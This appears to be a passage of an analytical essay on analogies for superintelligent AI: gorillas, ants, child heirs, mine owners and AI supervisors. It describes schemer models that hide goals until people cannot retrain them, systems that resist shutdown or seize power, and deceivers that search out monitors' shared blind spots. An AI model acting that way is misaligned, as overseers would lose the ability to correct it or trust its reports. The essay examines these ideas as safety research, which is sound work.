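Here z⁺ₜ comes from the chosen continuation after t moves, and z⁻ₜ comes from a rejected one. The condition requires the concept to be at least as present in the chosen continuation as in the rejected one after every move. When AlphaZero was avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, pushes most of the entries to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

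This produced many candidate concepts, so the researchers tested whether another machine could learn them. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions involving it, trained that version on examples, and tested it on new positions. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 17 would have survived both stages.

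The four participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions and calculations, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages, without saying which player was which. Turning them back into numbers of puzzles shows how small the test was:

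| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one of the first puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to its final square. The difference mattered because the advanced pawn left Black's king exposed, so White could sacrifice the queen several moves later. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and could explain why it worked. That player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards.

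Teaching did not seem to work for another concept, which involved valuing space on the board above material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected its move in a later puzzle. The players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

Four players are too few to show how well people in general could learn such concepts. If the lessons had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in 16. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group that took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and they acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty. The players may have learned something simpler than the concepts. Like Orne's volunteers, they could have worked out what the researchers were looking for and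 begun to favour moves that looked unnatural.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the journal version of their paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) conclude that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level". The players' explanations support this at least as much as their scores do, since a lucky guess would not come with a correct explanation of why a pawn mattered. The result is a counterexample to the idea that humans cannot learn what a superhuman system knows.

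The study doesn't show that people could learn everything such a system knows. The researchers had already discarded concepts that another machine couldn't learn, and their method could find only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the network. The pupils were among the best players in the world, and an ordinary club player might have learned nothing. If advanced AI is similar, only a small group of experts may be able to understand what a system is doing, and everyone else would have to trust them.

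The experiment also concerned plans rather than goals. All four grandmasters knew that AlphaZero's goal was to win, and the lesson showed them new ways to win. Teaching people a system's goals would be a different task, particularly if the system had a reason to hide them.

### Five more modest kinds of AI

Conitzer asks why talented researchers work on methods that, if his ant memoirs are right, would be far from adequate for a true superintelligence. He suggests that many of them have a more modest kind of AI in mind, perhaps without realising it, and describes five possibilities.

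One possibility is that AI will surpass us at everything, but not by much. It might understand every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. Conitzer doubts that intelligence stops so close to the human level, given how recently humans appeared. If it does, the rat and ant comparisons fail, because people could follow the system's reasoning with enough effort and help. The chess comparison still holds, since the system's plans would still surprise us, and the four grandmasters illustrate well how we might learn from it.

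Conitzer finds it more realistic that AI will be vastly better than us at some things while remaining worse at others. It might act much faster than people can, or design an organism that kills everyone, even if it could not keep itself running for more than a year. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect something similar. The chess comparison holds within the system's strong areas, and the KataGo example is a reason to look for weaknesses. The ant comparison could apply to one field, such as biology, without applying to the system's goals. A narrow advantage could still cause a catastrophe, so the system's failures elsewhere do not show that it is safe.

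AI might also become an extremely good imitator of people, with a shallow understanding that shows in occasional odd mistakes. It could still be dangerous because of its speed and scale, or because its presence slowly damaged something society depends on. The ant comparison fits this case poorly, since the system would mostly act as humans do. The chess comparison is weak too, because people could often predict what the system would do by asking what a person would do, though they might err by assuming it had a person's reasons.

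An AI system might also be able to build a superintelligence without being one itself. Overseers could deal with this system much as they would with a very able engineer. The main danger would be a concealed aim, which might lead it to build a successor that people had not asked for. The ant comparison would apply to the successor. Conitzer points out that the builder would probably understand how things look to a superintelligence no better than we do, so it would be another ant giving instructions, though perhaps a better informed one.

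The last kind of AI is far more intelligent than we are but has no access to what it is like to be human. Conitzer compares it to the scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson, who knows everything about the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room and so doesn't know what it is like to see red. He admits that the ant comparison is especially strained here, because humans have experiences of their own and might at least try to imagine an ant's. People would also know something important that the machine did not. The better comparison is with the experimenters who could not tell why their chickens preferred a certain size of cage. Unlike the chickens, people could explain what they wanted, although a description of pain might mean as little to the machine as a description of red does to Jackson's scientist.

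## Gorillas and the step from lower intelligence to lost control

Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do to the forests they live in. Several writers on AI worry that a superintelligence would put people in a similar position. This comparison is about power, so it could be right even if people understood the system's goals perfectly.

### Three versions of the argument

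In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2014) attributes humanity's dominance to its brains, noting that other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws. He argues that machines with more general intelligence than humans could become very powerful, and that our fate would then depend on them as the fate of gorillas now depends on us.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A review from the Cato Institute quotes his description of gorillas as a species with "essentially no future" beyond what humans allow. He defines the problem as whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. The gorillas' situation is a good reason to try to answer that question, but it isn't enough to settle the answer.

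Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, set out a more detailed version in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He calls it the "second species" argument, because humanity might become the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

In its simplest form, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Humans dominate gorillas because humans are more intelligent.
2. AI systems will be more intelligent than humans.
3. Greater intelligence will give AI systems power over humans in the same way.
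4. Humans will therefore lose control of their future.

The gorilla analogy leaves out what the AI systems would want. Ngo's version of the argument, in *AGI safety from first principles*, is that without a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that (1) people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, (2) these systems will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, (3) their goals will conflict with ours, and (4) they will gain control of humanity's future. In the conclusion, he says he is most confident in the first claim and least confident in the second, assuming for each claim that the earlier ones are true.

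An argument with four uncertain steps is weaker than any one of them. Suppose the probabilities, in Ngo's order, are 90%, 60%, 70% and 80%. These numbers are invented, but they match his ranking. The chance that all four claims are true is:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

A 30% chance of losing control of the future would still be alarming, and Ngo doesn't claim this is the only way AI could cause a disaster.

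Many people who warn about AI also rely on more than the gap in intelligence. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the reasoning of speakers in the debate. It attributes to four speakers the argument that this gap makes AI uncontrollable, and to 12 an argument that also depends on the system having goals with no place for humans.

### Why understanding would not save the gorillas

Suppose a gorilla learned exactly why a logging crew had arrived. She would know they wanted timber to sell, and perhaps which trees they planned to cut down next week. She might move her family in time, but she would still lose the forest, because she couldn't buy the land or fight people with guns.

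Gorillas' failure to understand human aims is therefore not the main reason they lack power. The comparison doesn't suggest that a superintelligence's goals would be beyond our understanding, and a system with a goal as simple as getting electricity could leave us as powerless as the gorillas.

Depending on a stronger party is also different from being harmed by it. Conservationists have helped mountain gorilla numbers recover since the 1980s. But the recovery could reverse if people lost interest in protecting the gorillas, and the gorillas would have no say in that.

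### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

An unarmed person would lose a fight with an adult male gorilla, and humans had roughly modern brains for well over 100,000 years before they had farms, guns or chainsaws. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) notes that human lifespans have risen from roughly 30 years before agriculture to over 70 today. That rise came from knowledge that people passed on and from large numbers of them working together, not from better brains, which have changed very little since then. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) likewise finds no species more successful than humans at going beyond what an individual can do.

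This is a good objection to the idea that one very clever machine would automatically dominate the world. It is weaker against the wider argument, because gorillas also live in groups and have had plenty of time to develop technology, yet they have nothing like ours. Intelligence seems to be necessary for that kind of culture, even if it isn't sufficient. Ngo's version allows for this, since he says human intelligence gives us control by letting us coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology.

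AI systems could also acquire a culture much faster than humans did. Developers already train them on enormous amounts of human writing, and Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among AI systems to be important in the move from human-level AI to superintelligence. Thousands of systems that shared everything they learned would be more like a society than like the unarmed person, who is a better comparison for a single system with no access to the outside world.

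The argument doesn't require intelligence to be a single scale. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has said that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell answers in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this does little to protect them from humans. An AI system would need to be better than us only at the things that keep us in charge, such as planning, inventing and organising.

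Ngo also attributes human success partly to our drive to survive and thrive. An intelligent species without that drive would not have taken much land from gorillas. If the drive is part of the explanation, AI systems would need something like it for the comparison to apply to them.

### Whether AI systems would act as one group

Humans have never agreed on a single policy towards gorillas. A logging company, a poacher and a park ranger want different things. Gorillas still lost much of their habitat, because people competing with one another cleared it. AI systems could have a similar effect on us without conspiring. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, also argues that AI systems that seek power are dangerous, but puts less emphasis than some writers on a single actor dominating the world.

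Disagreement among AI systems could still help people. Rangers protect gorillas from poachers, and some AI systems might similarly protect people from other systems. But gorillas can't dismiss a ranger who stops doing his job, and people who depended on AI systems for protection might also be unable to replace them.

Copies of the same system wouldn't necessarily cooperate either. Identical twins may have the same tastes, but their interests conflict when each wants the last slice of cake. Copies would have a better reason to cooperate if they all wanted the same result in the world, such as a particular building finished by June.

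The argument also treats humans as one group. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that is powerful enough to dominate humanity but faithfully pursues human goals. Whoever controlled it could have far more power than anyone has today, and might use that power to take over covertly or manipulate people into accepting them as leaders. Some humans would then keep control, but everyone else could end up in a position rather like the gorillas'.

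### Whether the systems' goals would conflict with ours

People harm gorillas because they want timber, farmland or minerals from the places where gorillas live, and rarely out of hatred. An AI system with no interest in people could similarly come into conflict with them over land, energy or computing power.

The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have objected that machines won't want power or survival unless people give them those desires. Russell replies that a machine would want to survive as a means to whatever objective it had, because it couldn't achieve the objective if someone switched it off. Greater intelligence also wouldn't correct a bad objective, just as a self-driving car that becomes a better driver doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

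Russell says in the article that this applies to "any objective", which is too strong; the book's "almost any" is safer. A system asked to translate one letter would gain little from controlling a power station, and a chess engine that considers only moves on the board does nothing to stop its opponent from closing the laptop. The incentive to gain power is greater when a goal is large and open-ended, so Ngo's claim about large-scale goals is especially important, though it is the one he is least sure of.

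He gives two reasons for it: many training environments reward a system for pursuing goals, and those goals may sometimes grow in scope when the system applies them to new situations. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) adds that systems trained like the most capable models of that time could learn to deceive people for higher reward, and could appear aligned when they were not. Evidence for these claims has to come from AI systems rather than from the gorilla analogy, because human goals came from evolution and culture.

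Russell's proposal to make machines uncertain about what people want, which he sets out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, shows why a very intelligent system need not resist its off switch. Suppose a household robot, whose only objective is to satisfy its owner's preferences, is thinking of throwing away a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner would be pleased, worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that she would be upset, worth −10. It has three options:

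- Throw the papers away: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Tell her the plan and let her switch it off if she objects: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The robot does best by leaving the decision to her. More generally, if U is the value of the plan to her and E is the average over everything the robot thinks possible, then:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is what the robot expects if she can block a bad plan. The right side is the best it can expect if it decides alone. The advantage disappears once the robot is certain that she would be pleased. If she also sometimes pressed the switch by mistake, the robot would do better by disabling it. The calculation assumes that she knows what she wants and that developers have managed the difficult part, giving the robot the right objective.

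### From capability to power

A system whose goals conflict with ours would still need some way to act on them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that a superintelligence could probably anticipate and counter any attempt to control it, because of its advantages in areas such as planning, memory and persuasion. Russell says we could no more "just switch it off" than we could beat the Go program AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares.

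The AlphaGo comparison is misleading. AlphaGo beat the best human players, but people could switch it off at any time because it could do nothing outside the game. Russell has in mind a system that has already taken steps to prevent a shutdown, but it would need an opportunity to take them. Without one, the system is like a brilliant prisoner in a locked cell, who has little power until he persuades a guard to lend him a phone.

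More capable AI systems could plausibly gain power over humans, but this would not happen automatically. Persuasion might be enough, and people may give AI systems access to money, computers and machinery because doing so is useful. Ngo thinks the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain them and how well people cooperate. Humans have some influence over all of these because, unlike gorillas, they are deliberately building the more capable party. A weaker party can also sometimes keep legal authority over a stronger one.

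### Why people do not trade with ants

A superintelligence that could overpower people might still prefer to bargain with them. A common objection is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks people are wrong about why we don't. They assume that ants have nothing to offer, or that we could just take what they have, but ants could clean the inside of pipes, chase away other insects or look for leaks in walls, and we can't take most of these services by force.

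Ants would also be cheap. Grace estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. She raises this to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour. Meat ants take weeks to strip a carcass, so she supposes that a colony needs three weeks to eat a 1.5 kg bandicoot, a small marsupial, or about 70 g a day. That is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

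Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell a colony that we'll put a plate of honey in the garden if it leaves the kitchen. Ants may also lack the concepts or memory to keep a deal. AI systems and people can communicate, so she thinks comparing our position to that of ants fails at the most important point.

A superintelligence might have many concepts that people lack, but Grace points out that a useful bargain needs very few. "Go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough for the ants. Monkeys in Bali bargain without language, by stealing tourists' belongings and returning them for snacks.

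Her argument is convincing about ants, but it focuses on whether the weaker party can understand and keep a promise. The ants would also need to know that people would keep their own promises. If a superintelligence could break an agreement without consequences, being able to discuss the terms would not make the agreement safe.

### Whether trade would protect people

Grace acknowledges that people may eventually have less to offer AI systems than ants could offer us, because ants can do things that humans can't, while AI systems may one day do everything people can. She expects this to take time, and people might still have a range of niche uses after AI becomes very powerful.

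Someone who is worse at everything can still trade. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because typing would take time away from operating. This shows that he can earn something, but it doesn't show that he can earn enough to live on.

The stronger party also has the option of taking what the weaker party owns. If it cares only about its own gain, it will prefer to trade when:

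v − w > r − c

Here v is the value of the weaker party's work, w is what the stronger party pays for it, r is the value of the resources it could seize and c is the cost of seizing them. Suppose people do work worth £100 to an AI system for £60, while their land and energy are worth £70 to it and would cost £50 to seize. Trade brings it £40 and seizure £20, so it trades. If a new machine can do the same work for £75, people's work is worth at most £75 to the AI system. Trade at the old wage then brings it only £15, and seizure becomes the better option. People could offer to work for less, but only down to the wage they need to live on.

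People could communicate with horses well enough to plough fields with them, and fed them in return. Then tractors and cars took over the horses' work, and the number of horses in the United States fell by more than three-quarters between about 1915 and 1960. Unlike horses, people can own property, and they might be able to live off it when nobody needs their work, but only as long as somebody enforces their property rights.

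Trade can even help the stronger party take over. The British East India Company began as a trading firm, and Indian rulers could easily communicate and bargain with it. It later acquired an army, collected taxes and governed large parts of India. Trade with a superintelligence would probably give people more time, which could be very valuable if they used it to secure protection that didn't depend on their usefulness to it.

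### Conquest and colonisation

People who warn about AI also cite conquests by small forces. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spaniards, and the Aztec Empire fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532 with an even smaller force. In Australia, British settlers seized land from Aboriginal communities across the continent.

The Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires did not belong to a more intelligent species than the people they defeated. Cortés had steel weapons, horses and many local allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed much of the population. Pizarro arrived after an Inca civil war. An AI system might therefore gain great power without being much cleverer than people, if it had better technology or organisation and could exploit human divisions. But these cases also weaken the first premise of the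 gorilla argument, because they show that factors other than intelligence can produce a huge difference in power.

The experience of Aboriginal Australians also supports treating understanding and control as separate. They could see that the settlers were taking their land, but knowing this did not enable them to stop it.

Estimating the likelihood of an AI takeover from such cases is much harder. Writers who want to illustrate the danger choose conquests that succeeded, but others failed. The Mapuche kept the Spanish out of much of southern Chile for centuries, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Fifteen successes would be a success rate of 75% if there had been 20 attempts, but only 10% if there had been 150. The cases are also not independent, because Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done.

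The Ethiopian victory also points to a difference between colonisation and the gorillas' position. Ethiopia fought partly with modern rifles bought from Europeans, and its soldiers could use them as well as the Italians could, whereas a gorilla could do nothing with a rifle. People might be able to use weapons or medicines that an AI system had invented, and even use other AI systems against it, but they could not copy an advantage that came from thinking a thousand times faster.

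## When the less capable party holds authority

Many people have authority over someone who knows far more than they do, whereas gorillas have no authority over people. Patients, for example, turn down operations, and company directors dismiss engineers whose work they cannot check. Even a baby can get an adult out of bed at night.

These arrangements work for different reasons. The more capable party may love the less capable one, or may earn more by serving it well. A rival expert may be watching, or a court may be ready to step in. An arrangement is a good model for AI only if what makes it work would still be there when the more capable party is a superintelligence.

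### Mothers and infants

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed that developers give AI systems something like a maternal instinct (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). Hinton expects any intelligent AI agent to acquire the subgoals of staying alive and getting more control, so he doubts that people can stay safe by trying to dominate it. The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby".

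A baby does not really control its mother. Its crying gets her attention, but she decides how to respond, and she will take it to be vaccinated however loudly it objects. Hinton seems to accept this, and he describes an AI that protects people without being under their control. TechCentral.ie (2026) quotes him as wanting "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", because people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother".

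The baby's main protection is its mother's motives. Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution did an enormous amount to shape them, and that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. Mothers who ignored their babies left fewer descendants. AI systems have no such history, so developers would have to produce the motive some other way, and Entrepreneur reports that Hinton doesn't know how. Instincts can also misfire. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has killed the warbler's own young, because the chick's calls and open beak trigger the same response. An AI system that learned to respond to signs of human happiness might similarly maintain those signs instead of caring for people.

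Hinton thinks most AI mothers would keep their maternal instinct even if they could remove it, because they wouldn't want people to die. This is plausible, since a loving mother would refuse a pill that made her stop loving her child. But if developers got the instinct slightly wrong, so that a system cared a great deal about people's safety and very little about their freedom, it would have just as much reason to refuse a correction.

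The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objects to the proposal itself, not to its difficulty. ABC17 News reports that she called it the wrong way to frame the problem and said nobody should have to give up their dignity. Her objection would still apply if the instinct worked perfectly, because children grow out of their mother's authority and humanity might not. Hinton would presumably answer that the alternative is worse, since he has said that an AI that doesn't parent him will replace him. That answer is convincing only if there is no other safe way to live with a superintelligence and no way to avoid building one.

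Hinton repeated the comparison at a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), which also notes that researchers still have no reliable way to make a superintelligence put human safety first. In November he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Both warned that the time left to make AI safe is shrinking quickly, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

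### Testing how a system treats weaker agents

Developers who tried to build a caring system would want to check whether they had succeeded. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose watching how a system treats agents less capable than itself. They call this the Shepherd Test, after the shepherd who feeds his sheep, guards them from wolves and sometimes kills one. They look for a system that cares for the weaker agents, controls them, uses them for its own ends, and can justify all this morally.

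Bouneffouf and colleagues' main example is a household robot that shares a home with a cleaning robot that gets stuck, a toy robot that breaks down and an artificial pet that needs charging. The household robot's reward depends only on how well the household runs. Freeing the cleaning robot would be very weak evidence of care, because clean floors raise that reward. Charging the pet would be better evidence, since it uses electricity and earns no reward. The proposal is conceptual, and they report no experiments.

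The rule for passing is odd because it can favor a less caring system. A system gets separate scores from 0 to 1 for using weaker agents, controlling them, caring for them without direct benefit, and giving priority to its own survival. To pass, it must score well above 0.5 on everything except care, where a moderate score is enough. If the pass marks were 0.3 for care and 0.8 for the rest, a robot that scored 0.4 for care and 0.9 for everything else would pass, but a gentler one that scored 0.9 for care and only 0.1 for using others would fail. Moral justification, one of the four things to look for, isn't scored.

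A system that passes therefore treats weaker agents roughly as farmers treat livestock. Bouneffouf and colleagues regard this as a mark of superintelligence, which may be fair, but nothing in the rule supports their expectation that such a system would avoid "domesticating" humans. A pass would be more useful as a warning than as evidence of safety. Even the gentler robot might not be safe, because its kindness to a toy that poses no threat is weak evidence of how it would treat people, who can switch it off.

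### The child heir

In 2021, Cotra, whose lion-cub comparison Barnett criticised, imagined a child who, unlike a baby, has to choose who looks after her. An eight-year-old has inherited a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult to advise her. She must hire someone to run the company, invest her money and make the decisions a parent would, such as where she goes to school. She can interview the candidates or give them a trial, but she can't see their CVs or speak to their former employers.

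Some candidates are Saints, who sincerely want to help her. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever pleases her now or fits the letter of her instructions. The rest are Schemers, who want the company's wealth and power for their own purposes.

The child could ask the candidates to explain their strategies, but she can't tell a good strategy from one that merely sounds good. She could show them how she would make each decision and hire whoever copies her best, but an eight-year-old's judgement would soon ruin the company. Or she could let each candidate run things for a while and see who makes her happiest or richest. A Sycophant would do well in that trial, and so would a Schemer who behaved perfectly until the job was permanent.

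An interview might favour the wrong people. Suppose she asks every candidate whether she has to go to the dentist. The Saint says yes, while the Sycophant and the Schemer say no, and she prefers their answer. The question would help her choose well only if she already knew that dentists were good for her.

In the comparison, hiring stands for training, which searches through a huge number of models and keeps one that behaves well. Cotra describes how this might produce a Schemer. Early in the training of a system that designs drugs, learning more physics and chemistry nearly always leads to better drugs, so the system ends up wanting that knowledge for its own sake. Later it realises that people would retrain it if they noticed. It therefore designs drugs as well as it can until people can no longer control it, and then pursues the knowledge. People could understand this goal, but the system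 conceals it from them.

The comparison assumes the candidates arrive with their characters already formed. A reader of Cotra's essay replied that developers in effect raise the adults they hire, and might spot a future Schemer while it was still a child. That could help a lot if there are early signs. Cotra also reports a more basic objection from optimists, who expect advanced models to behave more like tools and think all three types are too human.

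The heir's authority is worthless because Cotra leaves out everything that normally supports it. A real child who inherits a fortune has trustees, and a court can remove them if they steal. Cotra is justified in omitting these safeguards, since nobody yet provides them for a superintelligence, but the child is helpless as much because they are missing as because she is young.

### Clients and experts

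Adults also hire people who know more than they do. Economists call the employer the principal and the worker the agent, and they study how to get the agent to act in the principal's interests. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply this model to AI systems that delegate work to other AI systems.

An agent may have hidden information, which is something relevant that he knows before the deal and the principal doesn't. For example, a man selling a used car knows the gearbox is failing. The buyer can protect herself by asking for a warranty, which costs the seller little if the car is good and a lot if it is bad. An agent may also take a hidden action after the deal, as when a mechanic bills for three hours and works for one. The usual remedy is to make the agent's pay depend on results.

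Rauba and colleagues give the example of a mine owner who can't see whether her miner works hard. Hard work costs him the equivalent of $10 in effort. It gives a two-thirds chance of a $2,000 find and a one-third chance of a $500 one, and if he shirks, those chances are reversed. On a fixed wage he gains nothing by working, so he shirks, and she makes $1,000 on average before paying him. If she instead pays a bonus w for the larger find and nothing for the smaller one, he has no reason to shirk as long as:

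(2/3)w − 10 ≥ (1/3)w, which means w ≥ 30

Rauba and colleagues set the bonus at $100, but by their figures $30 is enough. With a $30 bonus, the finds are worth $1,500 on average and she pays him $20 on average, so she keeps $1,480. If she could watch him, she could pay him $10 for the effort and keep $1,490. The $10 difference is his "agency rent", the extra he earns because she can't see what he does.

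This works even if the owner doesn't understand mining, as long as she can recognise gold. Suppose the miner can make a small find look like a large one at a cost of $5, and she won't discover the trick for years. He will shirk, fake a large find whenever he needs to and collect $30 every time. On average, he gains about $27 instead of $10. She is left with $970, less than if she had paid no bonus.

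The economist Robin Hanson thinks this research should calm fears about AI. *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (Hanson, 2019) responds to Christiano, who had described people gradually losing control to systems that pursue easily measured targets or their own influence. Hanson says economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions, noisy results and easy coordination among agents, but that greater intelligence is not one of them, all else equal. He imagines a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, and suspects the child would do better if the available managers were smarter.

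Hanson is right that economists usually assume agents reason perfectly, but they usually assume the same of principals, so their models are of little help in understanding a gap in reasoning between the two. In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the literature extensively and asked several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. In such a model, the mine owner would have thought of the fake gold.

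One of the economists they consulted, Daniel Garrett, said it would be easy to write a model in which the principal overlooks a disastrous action and ends up rewarding it. He suggested that economists may have paid little attention to such models because the conclusion follows so directly. The shortage of papers is therefore poor evidence that more intelligent agents are safe. Hanson's claim also depends heavily on its "all else equal" condition, because a more intelligent agent would probably be better at hiding what it does and at coordinating with others.

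Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his fear didn't depend on unusually large agency rents. AI systems could collect ordinary rents, become rich as a group and later use their wealth in a conflict with people. The mining model ends when the miner collects his bonus, so it doesn't cover whether he later uses the money against the owner.

### Who enforces the contract

The bonus is also useless if nobody enforces the contract. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, replied to Hanson that agents betray their principals whenever they can get away with it, so what matters is whether institutions or rivals could stop an AI system from doing so. Carlier and Davidson thought people would soon stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. That seems optimistic, since people might not discover this until they depended on the systems, and a company that stopped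 first could lose business to one that carried on.

England has had a twelve-year-old king of the kind Hanson imagined. Edward V inherited the throne in April 1483, and his very capable uncle Richard governed for him as Protector. Richard arrested or executed the men most likely to oppose him, and by the end of June he was king himself. Edward was never seen again after that summer. Henry VI was nine months old when he became king in 1422, and he too had an ambitious uncle, Humphrey, who claimed the right to govern for him. The other lords refused to give Humphrey full powers, and Henry was still king when he grew up.

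Henry understood even less than Edward did, yet he was safer because several powerful adults could restrain one another and it suited them to do so. Two kings are far too few to establish a base rate, but they show that an able guardian can be a danger or a help depending on who else holds power.

### Research subjects and ethics committees

Laboratory rats have no authority over anyone, but they have some protection. They don't have to understand an experiment, because someone who does can refuse permission for it. In the United States, a committee that includes a vet must approve most animal experiments before they start. Other committees review research on people, and each must include at least one nonscientist and one member with no other connection to the institution.

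This protection has limits. Bouneffouf and colleagues point out that people regulate animal experiments but still justify the animals' suffering by appealing to human progress. The committee members decide how much the rat's interests count, and the rat had no part in choosing them.

A committee that reviews animal experiments can do its job because its members are about as capable as the experimenter. They can read his plan and ask why he needs forty animals when twenty would do. A committee of rats couldn't do this, and a committee of unaided humans might not be able to review a superintelligence's plans, which is why many people hope that other AI systems could do the reviewing.

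Oversight can fail even when the overseers are as capable as the people they oversee. From 1932, the United States Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis around Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them, and continued after penicillin had become the standard cure. In 1969, a panel of doctors reviewed the study and decided, with little dissent, that it should continue. The doctors understood the study well but shared the assumptions of the people running it. The study ended in 1972, after a former employee of the service took the story to the press.

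### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

*What Success Might Look Like* is a story about Alice, who is in the position of Cotra's heir but has much better support. She runs a company whose AI system, SuperMind, works at a level she can't follow. Each night Bob, a copy of SuperMind, turns the company's research into demonstrations that she can question in the morning. She doesn't understand the engineering, but she can make decisions about things she recognises, such as an enormous data centre under a mountain range.

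Other AI systems, built by a different company, check Bob's work and question him about his intentions. A man called Charlie also interviews him, although the author concedes that Charlie could never catch a superintelligence that meant to deceive him. Alice's protection comes partly from Bob's motives, since he likes people and wants their approval, and partly from rival experts. The author offers the story as a goal rather than a forecast, and assumes the technical problems are already solved.

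A footnote explains why a different company's systems do the checking. Models seem to find their own output unusually believable, even when another copy produced it. Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each supervisor misses one harmful plan in ten. If three supervisors make their mistakes independently, all three will miss the same plan only one time in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

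Three identical copies that make identical mistakes will miss one harmful plan in ten, just as a single supervisor would. More realistically, half of each supervisor's misses might come from a blind spot they all share. One harmful plan in twenty would then get past every supervisor, even if there were a thousand of them. A system trying to deceive them could succeed much more often than that by searching for the blind spot, as the program that beat KataGo did. Buying supervisors from several companies should help, but perhaps less than it appears to, because companies train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods.

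Supervisors may also see a problem and not report it. Cotra describes optimists who would reward one model for reporting another's misbehaviour, so that even a Sycophant would have a reason to expose a Schemer. Pessimists answer that most of the models may be Schemers that don't care about the reward, and that once they are collectively stronger than people, they would gain more by cooperating. The lords around Henry VI restrained Humphrey because each stood to lose if he took over, whereas AI supervisors might lose nothing from a takeover by a model with compatible goals.

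An AI system that supervises another is a principal and faces a principal's usual difficulties. Rauba and colleagues point out that the supervisor often has access only to the finished output of the system below it, not to everything that system processed or the reasoning behind its answer. Developers could give the supervisor more access, but this would take more time and computing power. Developers also depend less on bonuses than the mine owner did, because they can retrain a system to change its dispositions. But they still have to decide which behaviour to reward, and output that only looks good would mislead them just as fake gold misled her.

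Researchers have begun to measure how well AI-assisted supervision works, but their measurements may not settle a problem in Alice's story, which is set after people have lost the ability to force the AI systems to do anything. If the supervisors fail, nobody can overrule them. The doctors who approved the Tuskegee study answered to a public that could understand what they had done and a government that could stop it. For Alice to have similar protection, people would need to keep a way to stop the systems without relying on any AI system's cooperation.

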